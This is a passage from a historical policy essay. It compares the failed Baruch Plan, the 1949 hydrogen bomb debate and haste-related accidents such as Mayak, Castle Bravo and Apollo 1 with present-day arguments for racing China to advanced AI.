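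Baruch's best-known change was to add "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so the Soviet Union could otherwise have blocked any action against itself. The speech drew public praise, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

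Baruch's demand to remove the veto was also nearly pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no vote at the United Nations would stop them. Acheson made a similar criticism. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

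The order of steps mattered more. The original report already had the United States handing over its bombs last, and the consultants had set no date for it to stop making them. Baruch made the sequence harsher by asking for a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources at the start. According to the text of the speech relayed by Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the United States would make its concessions only when a system of control was in "effective operation" and punishments were in place.

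Wallace wrote to Truman in July to explain why the Soviets would object. He said they had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got or how much uranium the country had. Baruch was asking them to give up both at once, before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could then withdraw with its bombs intact and a knowledge of which Soviet sites to target.

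On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and those that had them would destroy them within three months.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials and plants | A UN authority owns them all, including the mines | The authority runs the dangerous plants, while private firms can mine and refine | Governments keep them |
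| American bombs | Given up at the end of a series of stages | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

The United States would never have accepted the Soviet plan. The plan provided no way to check whether anyone was building bombs in secret, and only the Americans had bombs to destroy.

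In the autumn the Soviets softened their position slightly. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, one of their scientific advisers, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, and Stalin approved on 9 November. The historian David Holloway gives this account from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it had no chance of being adopted.

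### Three explanations of the failure

The simplest explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Holloway thinks the files fit this view. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that doesn't mean they wanted an agreement. They had good reason to offer a sensible-looking alternative, even if they expected it to fail, because it made the Americans look bad.

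Others blame the Americans for offering terms designed to be refused. The historian Shane Maddock has called the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious about Baruch's motives, but they report that he and his team preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades without one. They write that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as were the Soviets.

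But a more conciliatory negotiator would have faced the same problem. Even if Truman had sent Oppenheimer with the original report, the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would have had to give up their bombs while unsure what was hidden in the Urals. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have given it a list of targets. Any sequence of these steps would have left one side exposed for a time, and the two sides trusted each other less every month.

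The argument that the monopoly itself made the terms unacceptable explains more than the other two. It explains why each government's plan required the other to give something up first. It also helps to explain Stalin's stubbornness, because he began his crash programme in the same month as the Hiroshima bombing. He might have wanted a bomb anyway, but the American success had shown him that it worked and that he lacked one.

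Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved it. A fair bargain would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

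### Why the United States did not use force

If the Soviet Union would not give up its programme, the United States could in principle have stopped it, and many people argued for doing so. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay wanted to use force while there was still time. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. One audience member remembered him going further and arguing for an attack before the Soviets had the bomb, because a later war would be far worse.

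The United States had very few bombs. In January 1946 a group of military planners assumed that they could use 196, when the country had about seven. The size of the stockpile was so secret that even Truman did not know it until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and he was visibly shocked. There were 13 bombs at the end of that year and 50 at the end of 1948. The Air Force also had trouble assembling and delivering them, and it didn't know where most of the targets were.

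The Soviet Union had the larger army. It kept about 175 divisions after the war, while the Western countries had 375,000 soldiers occupying Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. An American strike on the Soviet atomic plants would probably have started a general war, in which American planners expected the Soviets to overrun Europe and hold it for at least a year. Such a war would have killed millions of people. American voters had just been through one world war and wanted their soldiers home.

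Secretary of State James Byrnes at first expected the threat of the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. By late 1945 he could see that it was not helping him in negotiations, which was one reason he became willing to try international control.

The Americans also thought they had plenty of time. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed they lacked the industry and that the United States and its allies had bought up nearly all the good uranium. Since he controlled the secret information, he could tell anyone who disagreed that they did not know the facts. Many officials were so confident of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

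The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves began giving his estimate. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, although Bush and Conant had estimated the timing correctly in 1944. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the Soviets could hit back.

The monopoly may still have been worth having. The bomb gave the United States a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done if the Americans hadn't had it. But they never turned their lead into lasting safety, and the monopoly ended sooner than almost any of them expected.

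### Gaining a lead and then spending it

According to some of the best-known arguments for racing to advanced AI, the United States should get well ahead of China and then use the time gained to make AI safe or to reach a settlement on good terms. The Americans failed to use their nuclear monopoly this way in the 1940s.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a US government project to reach superintelligence first. He proposes that the United States use part of its lead to work on safety and, once it is clear that America will win, offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs.

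In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a version with more countries, in which an alliance of democracies would build up its own supply of chips and keep them from its adversaries. The alliance would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with any country that supported it. He hoped even the adversaries would eventually decide they were better off taking the deal than competing.

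Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first (GZERO Media, *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, 2026).

Buchanan's proposal has an advantage over the others because a leader can slow down to test its own systems without anyone else's permission. A settlement needs the rival's agreement, which Baruch's plan failed to get.

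### What the winner would do

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the winner would do with its lead. Suppose that the United States reaches AGI a year before China. China's leaders now know that AGI is possible, have a good idea of how to build it and are frightened enough to try. Branwen considers what the Americans could do with a year's lead and millions of AI systems. They could disable China's AI programme by hacking it, bomb its data centres, or license the technology to China to buy off its leaders. Or they could enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and then watch China catch up.

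He suspects they would choose the last of these because it is the easiest. He doesn't count asking the AI systems for a better idea as a plan, since they might suggest an option their owners had already rejected. He makes the same complaint about the Manhattan Project. The mathematician John von Neumann did have a way to keep the American monopoly, which was to bomb Moscow immediately. That might have worked, but the United States was never going to do it.

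The record of 1945 to 1949 mostly supports Branwen. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, several times the lead he imagines. It let the monopoly run out without anyone deciding to, because every way of using it looked worse at the time than waiting.

A defender of racing could reply that the comparison is unfair because AI would be far more useful to its owner than a few dozen bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops helping. If AI systems improve themselves, a one-year lead might grow instead of shrinking, and the leader might find ways to disable a rival's programme without killing anyone. This is possible, but the case for racing then depends entirely on a very fast takeoff, and the race would be to build the kind of system that people would find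 hardest to control.

Defenders can also say that Branwen asks too much. A country may want to be first only to stop someone else from being first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes much of Amodei's reasoning but agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. On this view, the Americans don't need a grand plan for the year after they win, just as they didn't need one to be glad that Hitler never had a bomb. This is a good argument for keeping up with a rival, but a weaker one for a sprint, which brings the dangerous period closer for everyone.

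### Whether a leader ever feels far enough ahead

To use a lead for safety work, a country has to know roughly how big the lead is. Groves misjudged the American nuclear lead by about sixteen years. Suppose that American officials think they are twelve months ahead in AI but could be wrong by eight. If they refuse to risk falling behind, they can spend only four months on extra safety work, even if the true lead is a year or more. If they can't say how far off they might be, they can't spend any time on it.

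A lead in AI is also hard to define. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other has more factory robots or better cyber defences. In 1946 the United States was ahead in atomic bombs and the Soviet Union in soldiers, and each government worried most about the other's advantage.

Competition at home makes this harder. Amodei now says that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese projects. But the leading American company may be only slightly ahead of its domestic competitors, and if it slows down alone, it loses that lead long before it has used up the country's lead over China. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together, and someone would have to force them or get them to agree.

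The monopoly years suggest that a leader who feels secure may see no need to give up any of its lead. People who worry that insecure leaders will be afraid to do so tend to overlook this problem. Groves and Baruch felt very secure. They thought the American lead would last decades, so they saw no reason to make a painful concession in 1946.

Buchanan's side can fairly reply that Groves did not expect American bombs to endanger the United States, so he had nothing to gain by slowing down. AI developers who can see their own systems misbehaving have a reason to stop that has nothing to do with China, and a lead makes it easier for them to act on it. This is the strongest part of the case for a lead, but it works only if the people in charge recognize the danger. The public had seen photographs of Hiroshima by 1946, but Zaidi and Dafoe expect the accident risks of AI to be harder to see than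 those of nuclear weapons.

### Whether a rival can trust the terms

China's leaders would have to decide whether to accept a settlement that their strongest opponent had written. Wallace's complaint about the two cards would apply again, because if China opened its data centres first and received the benefits later, the United States could take the information and abandon the settlement. A promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs would give China little protection if the United States had become strong enough to break it safely.

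AI might help with some of this. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries make binding commitments, which no government could do in 1946. But the leading country would probably have built the monitoring system, and its rival would have to trust that system. Skobel'tsyn wrote in 1946 that any international authority over atomic energy would "in reality, probably" be American, and a Chinese official could make the same objection to monitoring by an American AI.

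Aschenbrenner answers that China would not need to like the terms, because it would know it had lost. Some settlements may work this way, but Stalin never thought he had lost. He correctly expected to catch up. A deal offered from strength is attractive only to a rival that believes it can't catch up, and such a rival also has the strongest reason to do something desperate first. Bauschard warns that a huge American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

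The leading country could ask for less than full control. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has far less power than Oppenheimer wanted for his proposed authority, but countries agreed to join because they did not have to hand over their mines or bombs. The agency came too late to prevent the arms race. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

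## The hydrogen bomb decision and how long a lead lasts

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, President Truman had to decide whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb. American scientists had been thinking about this much more powerful weapon, which they called the Super, since the war, but nobody yet knew how to build one. Officials argued for about four months, mostly in secret. Several of the physicists who had built the first atomic bombs advised against trying. They lost the argument, but the later test records of both countries make it possible to estimate what the United States would have lost by following their advice.

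A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. Its size has a practical limit, because too much of the metal in one place starts a chain reaction early. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light atoms, mainly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion needs enormous heat and pressure, so a fission bomb has to set it off. Deuterium is cheap and won't explode by itself, so once the trigger works, designers can keep adding fuel, limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

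### The argument of 1949

The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, gave scientific advice to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but nobody on the committee wanted to make that effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

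The members asked for more fission bombs, including battlefield versions, and for work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. But they objected to the Super because it was too big to aim at anything except a whole region and its people.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. They argued that if the Soviets built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

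Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language about the weapon but proposed something closer to a deal. The United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. The panel thought no one could be sure a Super worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi expected that other countries could detect the explosion from a distance. Countries could therefore have partly verified the pledge without inspectors, which would have avoided the main problem with the Baruch Plan.

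Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed for the Super since the early 1940s, thought restraint was futile. He had told Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years. Herbert York had been the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. His book *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes how Teller, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the Commission's five members, set out with a few allies to win over the whole government.

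Strauss (1949) put the case for the hydrogen bomb to Truman that November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. In the attached memorandum, he argued that the Soviets could build the weapon, might have started years earlier, and would not give it up on moral grounds because they were "a government of atheists". If the United States renounced the bomb, the Soviet Union might end up as the only country with one. He also warned against publicly promising not to build it, because the Kremlin would not believe the promise and breaking it later, in a crisis, could look like preparation for war. He pointed out that some of the panel's members had recommended research on fusion bombs in June 1945.

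The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. They didn't explain why a country with a large atomic arsenal could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly. They also noted that hydrogen bombs could do the work of a larger number of fission bombs, which suggests that enough fission bombs could do the work of hydrogen bombs. Both sides of the American debate thought the Soviets might well go ahead, and they disagreed mainly about how much that would matter.

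Truman sided with Strauss. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

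### Who was ahead, and by how much

In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. A fission bomb goes off at one end of a heavy casing, and its radiation crushes a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. The main tests followed quickly. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
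|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | 400 kilotons | Single-stage bomb, about a fifth of its energy from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage, easily adapted for aircraft |
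| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

The American lead was just over three years, counting from Mike to the first Soviet two-stage bomb. But Mike was an experimental apparatus weighing about 80 tons, not a weapon. Counting from Bravo, which a bomber could have carried with little change, the lead was under 21 months. One could argue that the Soviets were ahead in August 1953, because the Layer Cake fitted in an aircraft. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) traces the American habit of denying that the Layer Cake was a "true" hydrogen bomb partly to politics, since somebody in Washington would have had to take the blame if the Soviets had nearly caught up.

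### If the United States had waited

York asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had taken the panel's advice and Stalin had ignored the example. He assumed the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, so it would still have tested King by November 1952. The Soviets would have exploded the Layer Cake in August 1953. The Americans would have seen at once that it involved fusion and started a crash programme.

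The actual American programme took about 32 months, from the spring of 1950 to the Mike test. At the same speed, a programme begun in August 1953 would have succeeded in April 1956. York thought it might have succeeded as early as September 1955, because the Americans would have had three more years of theory, results from boosted bombs and much better computers. The Soviet two-stage test came in November 1955, so the United States would have finished between two months ahead and five months behind.

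York considered this the worst plausible outcome. He thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because without Mike they would not have known that a much better design existed.

Five months would have made little military difference. Getting from a prototype to a useful number of bombs usually took several years, and the Americans could produce them faster. In 1955 they had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviets. They would also have had bombs like King, and the Soviet bomb of 1955 would have destroyed only about twice as much area as King, because very large explosions waste much of their energy. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys about a hundred times the area.

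Waiting also had a possible benefit. If neither side had found the two-stage design for a few years, the decision would have fallen to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin were. York put the odds of this well below even but thought the possibility was worth a small risk.

The usual reply, which is almost certainly true, is that the Soviets were already at work and would not have stopped. A Soviet team had been studying the problem since 1946. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a second team in June 1948, according to AIP's biography of him, *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that on 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton bomb for 1954. Sakharov later dismissed the idea that American restraint would have changed Stalin's mind.

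The reply leaves no basis for the hope that the Soviets would follow a good example. But it doesn't affect York's calculation, which assumes that they would carry on, so opponents of the Super could still be right that waiting was safe even if they were wrong about Stalin.

There are stronger objections to York's argument. Some Soviet scientists had been looking for a two-stage design since before Mike, although Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, supports York's claim that American tests helped them. News of Bravo convinced them that an efficient design existed, and within about two months they had worked out their own. Wellerstein and Geist add that by August 1955 the Soviets also had an enlarged Layer Cake ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It would have used about four times as much nuclear material as the two-stage bomb and had poor long-term prospects, but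 in York's alternative world it could have given the Soviets a megaton weapon by 1955 without any hint from the Americans.

York also assumed that American scientists would still have had their decisive idea on schedule. Teller and Ulam had it during the final calculations for a test that was itself a response to the Soviet bomb. Without the programme behind that test, the idea might have come much later. York also doesn't consider that even a harmless Soviet lead would probably have caused a worse panic in Washington than Sputnik did. Still, only a delay of several years, rather than several months, would have put the United States' ability to retaliate in any doubt.

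### How long a lead in AI lasts

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which do better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had the same ability. In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this example to argue that leaders in AI speed up their rivals' progress. Researchers had long suspected that extra thinking time would help, and o1 confirmed this, so competitors knew where to put their effort. The Mike and Bravo tests had the same effect on Soviet physicists, although the American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted three years rather than four months.

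Four months is a rough figure because it measures the time between public releases, and OpenAI had used the technique internally before September. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's earlier work, which is easier than overtaking the company. The evidence from 2026 is also unclear. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May that the leading laboratories were trading places on public leaderboards every month, and the claim that Z.AI had matched Anthropic's Mythos came from Z.AI itself.

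Companies give away some of the knowledge themselves. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model Meta had let anyone download, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

Companies can also learn from a rival's model without the rival's consent. One way is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. They also cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A company can close such accounts, but it can't sell access to a model without letting customers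 see the model's answers.

Espionage could also shorten a lead. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and consider the companies' data centres easier targets than government weapons laboratories.

The hydrogen bomb, though, suggests some caution about what spies achieve. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed accounts of American fusion research up to 1946, including a design that used radiation to compress the fuel. Goncharov says the Soviets made it a backup option and never analysed it. They rediscovered the principle in 1954, after they learned from the Bravo test that something better than their own designs existed. A stolen design is of limited use to people who don't yet see why it matters, but a thief can run a stolen AI model without that understanding.

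Not every lead disappears this fast. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, large investments and skills that nobody has fully written down. York had similarly noticed that productive capacity mattered more for the hydrogen bomb than the date of the first test. The American lead in computing power, about five to one over China in Segal's figures for 2025, is of this kind. It should last longer than a lead in ideas, although o1 and R1 showed that a new idea can make computing power matter less.

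If leads in ideas are this short, racing helps the leader less than it seems to, because the rival gets part of what the leader gains. Short leads also mean that an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat, as York thought one would have slowed the Soviets. This effect is limited, because Chinese companies now make discoveries of their own and a secret government project would leak less than a product on sale to the public.

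### What a lead in AI is worth

How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a system's capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every twelve months. A leader four months ahead is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable as its rival. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 2^4, or 16, times as capable. The rival stays behind by a factor of 16 even after its own systems start to improve at the same rate.

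The possibility of self-improving AI is the best argument that a short lead could be decisive. Segal thinks such systems could leave countries outside the United States and China permanently behind, and the same could happen to whichever of those two is trailing.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay exponential. In most technologies each improvement is harder than the last, and language models have so far needed many times more computing power to keep improving steadily. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and competitors to catch up soon after the competitors' own systems begin to improve themselves. If progress slows, the factor of 16 shrinks. Electricity is one of China's strengths, but chips are its main weakness, so hardware limits could as easily preserve an American lead as end it.

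Their larger claim is that the military AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. A country that builds the best military AI still has to build the next one, while its rival copies the last. The only lasting victory would be to disable the rival for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that people who talk about winning should say openly whether they want this. The United States had that option during its nuclear monopoly and didn't take it.

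Arbel and Tokson also think the economic benefits of a lead are likely to be temporary. Customers can switch models fairly easily, and most AI products, unlike a telephone network, don't become more useful to each person as more people join. They still think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other major industry.

The argument is weakest for superintelligence, where the case for racing is strongest. Arbel and Tokson concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and a system that could safely disarm a rival would in effect end the race. They then switch to a different argument, that deploying such a system before anyone knows how to align it would be reckless. That may well be right, but it is a claim about safety and doesn't show that winning would bring little advantage.

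In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe instead compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed nearly every industry. Electricity changed warfare slowly and in many ways at once, and it most helped countries with a broad electrical industry and the people to run it. On this view, a country gains power from AI by getting it into factories, hospitals, laboratories and armies, which takes decades of training and reorganisation. Ding makes the same point in his historical work on the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in several new industries, such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading better machine tools across its economy.

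If Ding and Dafoe are right, having the best model four months early is worth very little, and a country could lead in models for years and still fall behind. China's AI+ Initiative, which emphasizes applications, is close to what they would recommend. Segal reports that the EU, India, Japan and other middle powers are making a similar bet. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise examines how the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI develops.

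The two views apply to different technologies. The argument from self-improvement depends on AI designing better AI, whereas electricity could not design better power stations. History supports Ding and Dafoe, since every earlier general-purpose technology took a long time to spread. For a lead to be decisive, AI would have to break that pattern within the few months before a rival catches up. This is possible, but anyone who wants to justify a sprint has to show that it is likely, and it doesn't support racing for ordinary economic growth.

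### Would waiting be as safe now?

York's method also works for AI. If the United States held back and China didn't, the American lag would be the time the United States took to notice and catch up, minus the time China still needed to finish. In York's worst case, the Americans would have needed at most 32 months after the Layer Cake and the Soviets took 27, so the lag was five months.

The Layer Cake test was an unusually convenient warning. The Soviets could not hide it, it showed what they were trying to do, and it came more than two years before they succeeded. A Chinese laboratory could train a self-improving system without releasing it, so the Americans might notice late. But the Americans could use their greater computing power to catch up, and if they had paused only their most dangerous work, they could restart it quickly.

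Five months might also matter more than it did in 1955. The United States could tolerate being late then because it already had enough fission bombs to destroy the Soviet Union. It still has its nuclear arsenal, so it could tolerate a temporary Chinese lead in AI as long as Chinese AI could not stop American missiles from reaching their targets.

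## Haste and accidents in the nuclear and space programmes

York worked out what the United States would have lost by waiting. A comparison with racing also has to include what is lost by racing, and people who want to slow AI down usually say it is safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that competition to reach AGI could become a race to the bottom in both safety practices and regulation. The nuclear and space programmes had many accidents, so their records can be used to check whether haste makes a technology more dangerous.

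People in a hurry may accept a known danger because avoiding it would take too long, or be too busy to notice one that a less rushed team would have spotted. But some accidents happen because nobody understands the technology yet, and a slower programme would have had them too, only later.

### Mayak, 1948–1957

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet Union's first plutonium factory. Its reactor started in June 1948. A chemical plant next door dissolved the used uranium to extract the plutonium, which left large amounts of radioactive liquid.

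In January 1949 leaks in the reactor's aluminium tubes forced the managers to shut it down. Dropping the uranium out of the reactor in the usual way would have been much safer for the workers, but the Soviet Union had no spare uranium to replace it. Instead, workers pulled about 39,000 pieces of highly radioactive fuel out through the top for reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, helped to sort the pieces and received a large dose of radiation. The reactor was soon running again, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb that August. The managers knew about both options and chose the faster one, which makes this an especially clear case of trading safety for speed.

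The plant also had nowhere to put most of its liquid waste, so from 1949 it poured the waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from and washed in. Most of the radioactivity went into the river in 1950 and 1951, and for the first few years nobody warned the villagers. About 28,000 people lived along the banks, and officials eventually moved around 7,500 of them.

The explosion came later, on 29 September 1957. The cooling system failed on a buried tank holding 70 to 80 tonnes of waste, the water boiled away, and the dry salts blew up. The radioactive cloud drifted northeast, and officials moved more than 10,000 people over the following months. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989, when it blamed the failed cooling and faulty instruments.

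Haste explains the 1957 explosion less well than the dumping. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years by then, and no deadline required leaving a tank without cooling. The rush of the late 1940s probably contributed indirectly, since the plant's designers had made plutonium their first priority and waste their last. Secrecy also contributed, because there was no public inquiry and no outsider could complain. Stalin's government had used prisoners to build the plant, and it might have treated the villagers badly even without a race.

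Plutonium plants normally let used fuel sit for about three months so that its shortest-lived radioactivity fades. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State processed some fuel after only 16 days and deliberately let the radioactive gas escape, without telling the people downwind. American officials thought that the Soviets were in a hurry and processing fuel this early, and they wanted to practise detecting the gas from a distance.

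### Castle Bravo, 1954

When the United States tested the Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. More than half the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they thought would do almost nothing. In the explosion it broke up and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so the bomb had more fuel than its designers had planned for.

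This happened through ignorance. More laboratory measurements might have revealed the problem, but nobody had a reason to look, and there is no sign that anyone raised the possibility and was overruled to keep to the schedule.

The night before the test, weather officers told the commanders that winds at some heights were blowing towards the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, but they went ahead. The Navy had moved Rongelap's people as a precaution before testing much smaller bombs in 1946, but this time it left them there. Radioactive ash fell on them for hours, and the Americans did not evacuate them until about two days later. Ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. The boat's radio operator died that September. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the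 wind had shifted.

Postponing a test kept thousands of people and a fleet waiting in the Pacific, so the commanders had a reason not to wait for better winds. But the official accounts did not cite the schedule as a cause, and moving a few hundred islanders in advance would not have delayed the test. The commanders allowed too little margin for error in their predictions, a mistake people also make when they have plenty of time.

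### Apollo 1, January 1967

In 1961 President Kennedy publicly set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their sealed spacecraft as they rehearsed the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight.

The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The investigators never confirmed what started the fire, but it was most likely an electrical arc near the floor. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the crew could not open it at all once the fire had raised the cabin pressure. The first firemen arrived almost nine minutes after the crew reported the fire.

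The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the conditions "extremely hazardous" and said that the organisations in charge had failed to identify the test as dangerous. Those organisations therefore had no rescue team standing by and no procedure for this kind of fire. The board did not include schedule pressure in its findings. In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed "overconfidence and complacency". NASA, the American space agency, had used pure oxygen safely throughout its two earlier crewed programmes, and people had stopped thinking of it as a hazard. NASA itself had commissioned research on fires in oxygen, so this was not the kind of ignorance that lay behind Bravo's yield.

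Even so, there is considerable evidence of haste. The contractor delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 change orders after delivery. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5:30 pm the day before the test, and four more pages on the morning of the test. The Apollo 204 Review Board concluded that the revisions had not contributed to the fire, although they came too late for the test crews to learn them properly.

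James Webb, the head of NASA, came closest to admitting a trade-off. That November, he told the committee that some improvements to the redesigned capsule were based on knowledge gained after the fire, and others on knowledge that NASA had before the fire but could not use "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example but did not make clear which group it belonged to.

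In late 1965 NASA sent a team to review the work of the contractor, North American Aviation, because the company kept failing to make the progress that Apollo needed. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, part of a NASA history, both the spacecraft and one stage of the Moon rocket were behind schedule. NASA's witnesses told the Senate that the review had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy replied that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during the review, but they did not claim a causal link.

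People inside the programme disagreed about how much the schedule mattered. The American Institute of Physics quotes flight director Gene Kranz, who told his team on the Monday after the fire, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule". He said this had led them to shut out problems they saw every day. *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, describes a book that accused the agency of putting speed above safety, but the history itself concludes that meeting schedules was "not the whole story". *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that critics asked whether there was even a space race to justify the hurry.

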